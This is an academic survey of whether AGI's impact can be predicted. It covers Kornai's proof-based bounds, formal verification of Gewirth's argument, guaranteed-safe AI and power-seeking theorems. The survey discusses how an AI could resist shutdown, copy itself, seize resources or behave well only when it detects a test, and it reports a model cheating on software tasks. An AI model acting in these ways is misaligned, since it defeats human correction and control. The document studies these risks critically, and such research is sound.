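To predict a win, a forecaster needs a known goal, a clear definition of success, and evidence of who is better at achieving it. All three may be missing for an AGI in society. Yampolskiy observes that people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better", and Müller warned that the system may have no goals at all. Copies of one AGI might also work for customers who want incompatible things, such as two firms bidding for the same contract. Unlike chess, society has no rule that settles who has won, and there are no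 ratings based on thousands of earlier contests between AGIs and everyone else.

Even a forecaster who knows an AGI's goal may be unable to work out its impact. Suppose a company instructs an AGI to raise its profits, and the AGI is very good at this. The forecaster can expect profits to rise, but the AGI might raise them by inventing a product, dismissing half the staff or lobbying for a favourable law, and these have quite different effects on everybody else. Unlike in chess, where only the result counts, much of the impact on society comes from the methods used, which a less capable observer cannot foresee. Yampolskiy similarly writes that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe.

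An agent may also succeed by means that people would not recognise in advance, because it knows facts that they don't. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, call this "strong cognitive uncontainability". They point out that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. Forecasters should therefore distrust any claim that an AGI could not do something if the only reason given is that nobody can think of a way.

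Excluding outcomes rests on firmer grounds. Yampolskiy cites Michael Nielsen's proposal to rule out whatever contradicts the laws of physics. Even a very intelligent agent will presumably not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Yampolskiy also cites Nick Bostrom, who thinks that economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable. Bostrom adds that the values of the first superintelligence's builders might narrow the likely futures to fairly few, although this helps only if the builders manage to give it those values. Even if nobody knows an agent's final goal, the agent might pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that help with many different final goals.

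### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper's argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) would apply even if AGI were no cleverer than its forecasters. He argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. He supports the second premise by claiming that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. For example, a physicist who predicted the content of general relativity in 1900 would have had to work out the theory, and so would have discovered it then.

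The argument seems even stronger for AGI. If AGI systems do much of the world's research, their discoveries will shape history, and the people trying to predict its course will know less than the systems do.

One can predict the rate of discovery, or its total effect, without predicting what anyone will discover. When Gordon Moore first extrapolated the number of components on a chip in 1965, he could not have described the inventions that would keep the number rising. He got the rate wrong, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time from one year to two, but the trend then lasted for decades. Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law highly successful. They check it by imagining slightly different histories, and they find it hard to think of events that would have broken the trend while technological civilisation survived, except perhaps the loss of free markets. The check is informal, and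 the trend was partly self-fulfilling.

Prediction can also be difficult in much simpler systems. Wolfram holds that nobody can work out the complex behaviour of some programs without running them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They found that some processes of this kind become predictable when one ignores the small-scale detail.

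Popper accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. An estimate of how wages would change if AI could do a given share of office work at a given price is a prediction of this kind. He objected to the belief that history as a whole follows laws that can be used to predict its course, and the claim that AGI will inevitably bring abundance, or ruin, is open to the same objection.

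Predicting the total effect of discoveries works best when many of them each contribute a little, because it then matters little which ones fail, and works badly when one outweighs all the rest. A forecaster who extrapolated the power of explosives in 1937 would not have predicted the atomic bomb, because nuclear fission was not discovered until 1938. AGI might raise economic output through thousands of small improvements, while its worst harm might come from a single new weapon. Popper's argument therefore weakens forecasts of catastrophe more than forecasts of growth. Past rates of discovery are also a poor guide if whoever does the research changes, as would happen if AGI took over from human scientists.

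### Which claims about impact survive

A forecaster can avoid all these objections by stating a probability, choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on one particular plan or invention, and spelling out the conditions. Suppose she says that if AGI could do a bookkeeper's whole job for a tenth of the wage, and the law allowed it, the number of human bookkeepers would probably halve within ten years. She could well be wrong about how fast firms would change or how much more bookkeeping they would want at the lower price, but economists can now collect the evidence she needs about firms and prices. She doesn't have to analyse the AGI's code, guess its moves or anticipate a discovery.

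Forecasters can also predict who will win a contest if the goal is clear and there is evidence of who is stronger. If an AGI trades shares for profit and has a long record of beating human traders, it will probably keep taking money from them, even if forecasters can't predict its individual trades. Its effect on market stability is harder to predict because that depends on which trades it makes.

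Forecasts of how an AGI would cure a particular disease, or of the exact steps by which it would seize power, are much weaker. They can still serve as scenarios if nobody mistakes the details for predictions. No general procedure can guarantee that no AGI will ever do harm, although engineers may be able to prove narrower properties of a system they have designed to allow such proofs.

We can be certain that an AGI will be unable to do some things. One is solving the halting problem, which means determining, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. No computer program can do this, and an AGI is a computer program.

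## Limits on behaviour by mathematical proof

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, written for the Oxford conference, András Kornai (2014) tries to add wiping out humanity to the list of things that an AGI provably cannot do. He combines a style of estimation from mathematics with an argument about rights from philosophy, and he wants a computer to check the argument. He sets a limit only on the worst that AGI could do and does not estimate its benefits.

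### The method of bounds

A bound is a proven limit that a quantity or behaviour cannot cross, and one can often establish it without computing an exact value. Kornai's example is a man with 1,000 books who decides to keep the best 500. His computer can evaluate a billion selections a second, and he wants to know whether it could try them all. The exact number of selections is 1000! divided by the square of 500!, which is tedious to work out. A rough estimate is much easier:

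1. He can keep or discard each book, so there are 2^1000 possible collections of all sizes.
2. Sort these collections by size, from 0 to 1,000 books. This gives 1,001 groups, and the group of 500-book collections is the largest.
3. The largest group must be bigger than the average group, so it contains more than 2^1000 / 1001 collections, which is over 10^298.

The search would take more than 10^289 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even a computer that performed one operation per Planck time, the shortest interval that has a clear meaning in physics, would need about 10^254 seconds. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the whole universe could perform about 10^120 operations, which is far too few for the search.

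The true number of selections is about 25 times larger than the bound, but the error does not change the answer. Kornai draws the general lesson that a forecaster can gain reliability by giving up precision, because a short, crude argument has fewer places to go wrong. To illustrate this, he imagines a superior intelligence that offers $100 to everyone who enters a room and pushes a button, but they will all die if a certain theorem is false. Kornai expects few people to take the bet on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is scattered over 20,000 pages. He thinks that most people who know the proof of the first Sylow theorem, a basic result about finite groups, would gladly take the bet on that theorem.

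A reliable bound can mislead a forecaster if it applies to only one way of solving a problem. Kornai's inequality rules out finding the best 500 of 1,000 books by exhaustive search, but it doesn't show that no AGI could find them. If the value of a collection is just the sum of the values of its books, a computer can rank the books and keep the top half in a fraction of a second.

In Kornai's other example, the goal itself is impossible. No AGI can square the circle, that is, construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand Lindemann's 1882 work on the number π implies that no such construction exists, regardless of the AGI's intelligence, goals or ability to rewrite its own code. Yet an AGI could construct a square whose area is as close to the circle's as anyone likes, which would be enough for most purposes. A useful bound on impact would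 have to cover every route to the harm, including results that only approximate the one proved impossible.

### One error in 10^64 operations

In an appendix, Kornai works out how reliable a safeguard against AGI would have to be. Designers of radioactive equipment try to keep its emissions well below natural background radiation, and he treats natural mass extinctions as the background danger to humanity. Five great extinctions in the past half billion years give roughly one every 10^8 years. He then imagines an AGI that could cause a comparable disaster by pushing the wrong button, and assumes that it performs at most 10^56 logic operations a year. To be no more dangerous than nature, it may make at most one such error in

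10^8 years × 10^56 operations per year = 10^64 operations

Kornai compares this with the precision of physics. Physicists know one property of the electron to about 12 digits, and gaining another digit in such measurements takes at least two decades. He concludes that no physical safeguard could be reliable enough and that only a mathematical guarantee would be. Because published proofs also contain errors, he wants a computer to check the guarantee.

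The figure of 10^64 is not robust. Kornai says he derived the number of operations from the Planck time, but one operation per Planck time gives about 10^51 operations a year, not 10^56, so the requirement would be one error in 10^59 operations. For an ordinary processor of 2014, which he credits with about 10^17 operations a year, it would be one in 10^25. The risk to people is the same in all three cases, one catastrophe in 100 million years, and only the assumed speed of the machine differs. Kornai also counts as if any faulty operation could cause a catastrophe, although most computer errors do nothing worse than crash a program.

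His comparison with physics is also weak, because engineers can make failures rare without measuring anything to 64 digits. Three independent locks that each fail once in a thousand times will all fail together once in a billion. A better reason to distrust physical safeguards is that an intelligent agent might look for a way to defeat all three locks at once, so their failures would no longer be independent.

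Kornai's own remedy could not meet the demand either. Even if the proof were perfect, the AGI would have to reason on physical hardware, and Kornai admits that a large enough burst of gamma rays can always alter its memory. He also accepts that releasing an AGI would be no less risky than raising another human, who might become a dictator, which has happened far more often than once in 100 million years.

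### From having a purpose to respecting rights

For the guarantee itself, Kornai turns to the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. He called such a being a "prospective purposive agent", meaning one that acts for purposes of its own or can be expected to. Kornai believes that any AGI will fit this description. He gives the main steps as follows, with the numbers from a longer summary by the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld:

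- (1) I do something voluntarily for some purpose.
- (2) That purpose is good by my own standards.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
- (5) I have a right to them, though perhaps nobody else does.
- (9) Other purposive agents have a right to theirs.
- (13) Every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

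"Good" in step (2) means only "worth pursuing". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, even a burglar considers his purpose good in this sense, or he would not act on it. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's unforced choice, and well-being includes life, health and whatever else one needs to act successfully. Gewirth argues that since I can't do without freedom and well-being, I must hold that other people should not interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right. Since my only ground for the claim is that I am an agent with purposes, I must accept the same claim from every other agent.

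Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that anyone can derive what ought to be from what is. Gewirth tries to avoid this problem by arguing from each agent's own point of view, rather than claiming that agents have rights because they have needs. He concludes only that every rational agent must believe that all agents have these rights, which may be true even if no such rights exist. This suits Kornai, who wants to predict what an AGI will do and doesn't need to settle what is right. But he must still show that the AGI would act on the belief.

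Many philosophers reject Gewirth's argument. Kornai quotes Kai Nielsen, who wrote in 1984 that its central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find where. He also quotes E. J. Bond's 1980 complaint that Gewirth would turn wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai hopes Bond's description is accurate, because a more competent AGI would then be less wicked. Both remarks are objections to the conclusion, and a critic still has to show which step of the argument fails.

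The move from (4) to (5) is often criticised. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player needs to keep her king safe and will defend it, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. An AGI could similarly regard its freedom as indispensable, and protect it by force, without claiming any right to it.

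The inference to (9) is also doubtful. Suppose an AGI believes that people should leave it alone because interference would frustrate its purposes. To be consistent, it must admit that a human has the same kind of reason to want to be left alone. But the human's purposes are not the AGI's purposes, so it isn't obvious why the AGI should care about them. Gewirth would reply that the AGI has already claimed a right simply as an agent, so the right must extend to all agents. This reply works only if he has established step (5).

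Gewirth's conclusion appears to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence might, for example, want only to make paperclips. Kornai claims that an error-free version of Gewirth's argument would override the thesis for any AGI able to understand it. He also points out that criminality and IQ are negatively correlated among humans. But Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and an average tendency in one species is little evidence about that.

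Whether Gewirth's argument conflicts with the orthogonality thesis depends on what intelligence is. If intelligence is skill at predicting events and choosing means to an end, an AGI could accept every step of the argument and still turn everyone's belongings into paperclips. Its actions would contradict its moral beliefs, but this need not make it any worse at achieving its goal. The argument refutes the thesis only if an agent that accepts a moral conclusion must also act on it.

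### Checking the argument by machine

Gewirth's full argument takes up 380 pages, and the outline in Beyleveld's book takes 60. Both are too long for Kornai, who wants arguments short enough that no mistake could go unnoticed, so he called for a formal proof that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) produced one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules.

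Fuenmayor and Benzmüller needed a logic that could express obligation, possibility and the word "I". They used a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones for obligation and possibility. Duties in this logic can depend on circumstances, and it can represent without contradiction a duty that arises only when someone has violated another duty, such as the duty to apologise for breaking a promise. They used David Kaplan's logic for "I" because it covers words whose reference depends on the speaker. It counts a sentence as valid if the sentence is true whoever utters it, in that speaker's own situation. This allowed them to represent what every agent must accept from its own point of view.

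In the formal version of Gewirth's view, an agent has a right to something if nobody ought to interfere with the agent's having it. Gewirth's own view is broader, since he also required agents to help others who cannot secure freedom and well-being by themselves, when they can do so without comparable sacrifice. An AGI that respected only the formal version could let people starve as long as nobody was stopping them from eating.

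The proof did not go through on Gewirth's stated premises alone. The premises that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added include these:

- Being an agent is an essential property, so whoever is an agent from one point of view is an agent from all of them.
- If something is possible, then it ought to come about on the condition that it is good for some agent by definition.
- If something ought to be the case, then it also ought to be possible.
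- Somebody is interfering with a state of affairs if, and only if, that state of affairs is no longer possible.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes the issues that the computer revealed in Gewirth's argument as minor. But the premise about goodness is not minor, because it goes from what is good for an agent to what ought to be, a step that critics such as MacIntyre reject. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller limit the premise to things that an agent must value by definition, and they could find no weaker premise that would suffice, but a critic can still reject it. The premise about interference also has the strange consequence that if an earthquake makes a person's well-being impossible, somebody must have interfered.

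Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also tested whether their premises contradict each other, using a program that searches for an imaginary situation in which all the premises are true. It found one with a single individual and two possible worlds, so the premises are consistent. The first version of the proof, from October 2018, showed that every agent must claim the rights for itself. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which every agent must accept that all agents have the rights. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in less than a second.

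This check makes a logical error between the formal premises and the conclusion very unlikely. It doesn't establish that the premises are true, or that the formal terms mean what Gewirth meant by "good" and "right". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they aren't defending Gewirth's theory and that the value of their work doesn't depend on Kornai's claim about AGI.

In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) used a computer to verify a version of the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that God exists. An atheist can accept that the proof is valid and still reject one of its premises. The work was nevertheless useful to philosophers, because they also used a theorem prover to find a contradiction among the premises in Gödel's own manuscript, which human readers had missed for decades.

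### Recognising humans and acting on the proof

Kornai discusses three difficulties that would remain even if Gewirth's argument were flawless. One is that the AGI would have to recognise humans as agents. Few people have qualms about poisoning termites, and an AGI might see humans similarly. Kornai suggests building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into an AGI that it would not want to lose it, much as few people would give up a large part of their brain. Alternatively, someone might prove that every rational agent must, as a precaution, treat whatever looks and acts like an agent as one. He also thinks humanity should behave better, for instance by preventing famines, because a higher intelligence would have little reason to favour a species that treats its own members so badly.

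In their formal proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assumed that agency is essential and derived from this that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is an agent from everyone else's. Their logic offers no method for identifying agents, so a machine looking at a street through a camera would still have to work out which of the moving objects are agents.

An AGI might also accept the proof and ignore it. Kornai cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational, so a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can carry on as before. Just as people eat cheesecake when they know they shouldn't, an AGI with conflicting drives might act against its own reasoning on a larger scale. It might also delegate prohibited actions to a simpler machine that cannot follow the argument.

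Finally, a proof is only as reliable as the system of logic it uses. An AGI that rejects one of the rules of that logic can also reject the conclusion. Kornai hopes that competition between AGIs would discourage them from ignoring the proof or choosing a logic that avoids it. He would like a theorem showing that if a system of logic contains Gewirth's argument, any system that can prove more must also prove that argument. AGIs that respect rights would then reason better than their rivals and could restrain them. Kornai calls these remarks speculative. Even if someone proved the theorem, it would concern only what an AGI can prove, and an AGI could still use the better logic to design better weapons and violate the rights it had proved to exist.

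Nine years later, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, proposed a way to study whether an AI system would follow its own moral reasoning. Their proposal is to join a theorem prover to a system that learns from experience, and confine both to a sealed environment where the only possible action is proving theorems. Developers would work through four series of problems, from manipulating formulas to moral reasoning, and could then compare designs in which logic can overrule learned drives with designs in which it cannot. As with other tests, a capable system might behave well only because it recognises the sealed environment. Kornai and colleagues also acknowledge that the moral problems have no generally accepted answers, and that much of the proposal is still only a plan.

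### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Kornai was looking for a proof about every rational agent. A later programme aims to prove things about particular systems, which the undecidability of the general problem does not rule out. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors include Omohundro, who had proposed formal proofs of safety in the Oxford volume. A guarantee of the kind they want has three components:

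- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct

For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to each command, with probabilities for weather and demand. The specification might require the chance of a major blackout to stay below one in a million per year, and the verifier would have to prove that the controller meets this requirement. The result would be a forecast of impact with a proven limit, conditional on the world model being accurate.

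Such a proof holds only if the world model is correct, and critics regard this as the weak point. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to turn them into strong guarantees about it. For example, in 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its code does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware behaves as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets through timing effects in processors that the proofs did not cover. A society is much harder to model than a processor, and a guarantee that an AGI will not cause mass unemployment would need a model of how employers, workers and governments respond to it.

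Supporters of the programme reply that the model need not be exact. Engineers can require the guarantee to hold in every one of a set of models. They can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler, trusted system when the two diverge. Dalrymple has pursued this approach through the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The approach suits a power grid, where operators can measure deviations within seconds and have a safe state to fall back on. It would be much less effective against a gradual shift of political power, since people might notice the change late and have nothing to switch back to.

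The verifier's part of the work has become much faster. When Kornai was writing, a team of 15 people, many of them part-time, had just spent six years on a machine-checked proof of a single theorem about groups, about 170,000 lines long. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. reported that its AI system Gauss had taken three weeks to complete a machine-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, on which human experts had made only partial progress in 18 months. That same year Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. If proofs about AI systems become as quick to produce, engineers could repeat a proof every time they correct the world model, but they would still have to find out from observation where the model is wrong.

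## Deducing behaviour from models of ideal agents

Engineers can prove things about a particular system only once they have designed it, but a forecaster can deduce what an ideal agent would do without knowing anything about an AGI's design. An ideal agent always takes the action that maximises some quantity. The forecaster works out what it would do in a given situation, then predicts that real systems will do much the same as they become more capable. Economists reason this way when they derive demand curves from imaginary consumers who maximise their own satisfaction. The deduction can be as strict as any in mathematics, so most of the doubt is about whether real systems resemble the ideal agent.

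### The chess machine

The best-known argument of this kind is about a robot that plays chess. Omohundro (2008) claimed that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things. They would follow from its goal, which we can take to be winning as many games as possible:

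- The robot can't win games while it is off, so it will try to stay on.
- If the robot had copies elsewhere, they would go on playing after its destruction, so it will try to make some.
- With more computing power it could examine more moves, and with money it could buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will try to get both.
- If someone gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to win, so it will protect the goal it has.

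The points about copies, books and tutors come from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website. He called these tendencies "drives". Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* quotes Omohundro's 2014 paper for the Oxford volume, in which the robot's harmless goal leads to "breaking into computers and robbing banks". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection to one conditional sentence about chess and said that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

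In 2012, Bostrom extended the argument from chess to goals in general. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he listed are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. If he is right, forecasters can predict part of an AGI's behaviour without knowing its final goals, which they can't infer from its intelligence under the orthogonality thesis.

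*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program can't even consider robbing a bank, because its goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, which consists of board positions. This is correct for ordinary chess programs. Deep Blue never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, and a faster Deep Blue wouldn't have tried either. To resist being unplugged, Omohundro's robot would need a model of the world that includes itself and its off switch. A language-model agent that writes and runs programs on a networked computer can reason about such things, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

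The computer scientist Marcus Hutter formalised the ideal agent as AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of its environment. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that contradict what it has seen. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because this would require solving the halting problem to determine which of infinitely many programs will ever produce another observation and which will run for ever without one. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that death is equivalent, for AIXI, to receiving zero reward for ever, so it avoids death if its rewards are positive and may seek death if they are negative.

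### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the informal argument with a proof. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model for systems that learn from rewards. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action. A reward function R then assigns a number to every state. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

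R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total from any state.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

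POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows why optimal agents tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent can choose "off", which leads to one end state, or "on", which leads to a junction with a choice of three others. It can never leave an end state. We draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four lie beyond "on", so "on" is optimal with probability 3/4. If "on" led to 99 end states instead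 of three, the probability would be 99%. The agent doesn't value survival or control for its own sake in either case.

If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of the "off" state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Of the 24 possible assignments, 6 give the 10 to "off" and 18 give it to one of the states beyond "on". Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this count. If relabelling some states turns the long-run outcomes available after one choice into a subset of those available after another, then, under certain technical conditions, at least as many assignments favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the other.

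Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. For most reward functions, then, a policy that maximises long-run average reward will avoid shutdown if it can. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost's touch leads to "game over", while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions.

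Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't proved, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. This would matter far more to society than their result about shutdown. Seeking power in their sense also isn't always optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

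### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are not optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. This gap between the theory and real systems turns out to be fairly small. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many agents that make mistakes, as long as changing an agent's goal can redirect its behaviour.

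The assumption about goals is harder to defend, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Suppose training has a 90% chance of giving the agent in the example a goal for which "off" is best whenever its operators ask for it, and otherwise produces a random goal. The probability that "on" is optimal then falls from 75% to 7.5%. That may still be too high for a system with millions of copies, but the forecaster's estimate depends mostly on the 90% figure, which she can't derive from the theorem. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

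The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting how many rearrangements of an agent's goals favour a behaviour may reveal very little about what an actual agent will do. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one, because the causes of his values don't select at random from the possible rearrangements.

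A supporter of the theorem can reply that we know much less about what causes an AI's goals. Training rewards certain behaviour, but many different goals may lead to that behaviour in training and to different behaviour later. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) therefore considered only goals that fit an agent's training rewards. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach is closer to how developers make AI systems, but they still had to make an assumption about which of the compatible goals the agent learns.

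In his most damaging objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders must then either accept that developers could make agents safe by adding Dreamland, or explain why an agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same.

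The small example has the same weakness. Suppose a modeller divides "off" into six end states that differ only in the time at which the machine's clock stopped. There are now nine end states, each equally likely to be the best, and only three lie beyond "on". The probability that "on" leads to the best end state therefore falls from 3/4 to 1/3, although nothing about the machine or the world has changed. A sensible agent would presumably value all six "off" states equally, but then their rewards are not independent, and counting states no longer gives the probability. A forecaster therefore has to know which differences matter to the agent, which is part of the knowledge she hoped not to need.

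### When power is worth the trouble

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, it would be irrational for an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to collect resources first, since this would delay the milk.

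Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and works out which choices a rational agent would then tend to make. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or improving its own thinking. He warns that having more choices later is not the same as having power in the ordinary sense.

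Others reject more of Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024) argues that accepting either of two accounts of what it means to promote a goal undermines the case for existential worry.

The milk example favours Gallow's argument because the errand is short and easy. An AGI told to maximise a company's profits over ten years would have far longer to benefit from acquiring money, computers and influence early. Forecasters would therefore do better to study the goals that companies are likely to give their agents than to imagine random ones. Gallow concludes that we need less speculation and more careful empirical work.

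To predict a catastrophe, one must also show that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad observes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sound moral reasons.

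The refusal is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would take every instruction literally, since a present-day model already recognised what the instruction left out. It is weaker evidence about how a model will behave, because a model can explain why cheating is wrong and still cheat when it has a task to finish. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on ordinary software tasks.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He describes each situation by the set of lotteries that it makes available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then proves two results about agents with random goals:

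- If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, an agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it extends the other's range in every direction, an agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Real choices seldom meet these conditions, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation the agent can eliminate any outcome it likes, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another it can raise any outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. The better choice depends on the agent's tastes:

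| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it eliminates one | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes good, one bad) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome good, three bad) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent she is dealing with can't say which situation it will prefer.

The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would prefer this to nearly every alternative, unless it had to give up a great deal to try or already had excellent prospects. Tarsney expects instrumental goals to be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world of many rivals, where none can hope for absolute power and trying for it is dangerous. He remarks that even a 50% chance that the first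 superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

### A warning or a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis about AI drives into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, which they judged nearly certain, is that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives. The strong claim is that such an AI very probably would develop them, which requires several more assumptions. They concluded that Omohundro's work is much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

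Armstrong and colleagues tested Omohundro's proposed AI drives against human behaviour. Many people turn down powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. If an AI can have any motives that a human can, the drives can't be inevitable. Omohundro also expected an AI to turn itself into a consistent maximiser, because others could exploit its inconsistencies. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people are inconsistent and lose only a little by it, for example when they buy extended warranties. An AI might also consider the change too risky, since a pure maximiser will sacrifice anything that its stated goal leaves out, including things the AI now values.

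By 2014, critics had repeatedly proposed quick refutations of Omohundro's argument that didn't work, which counted in its favour. Gallow and Thorstad have since made more careful objections, but mostly to the strong claim. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest a use for the model that these objections don't rule out. The developers of an AI could take Omohundro's agent as a baseline and explain how and why theirs will differ. Economists similarly find supply and demand curves helpful, although nobody behaves exactly as the curves assume.

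### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

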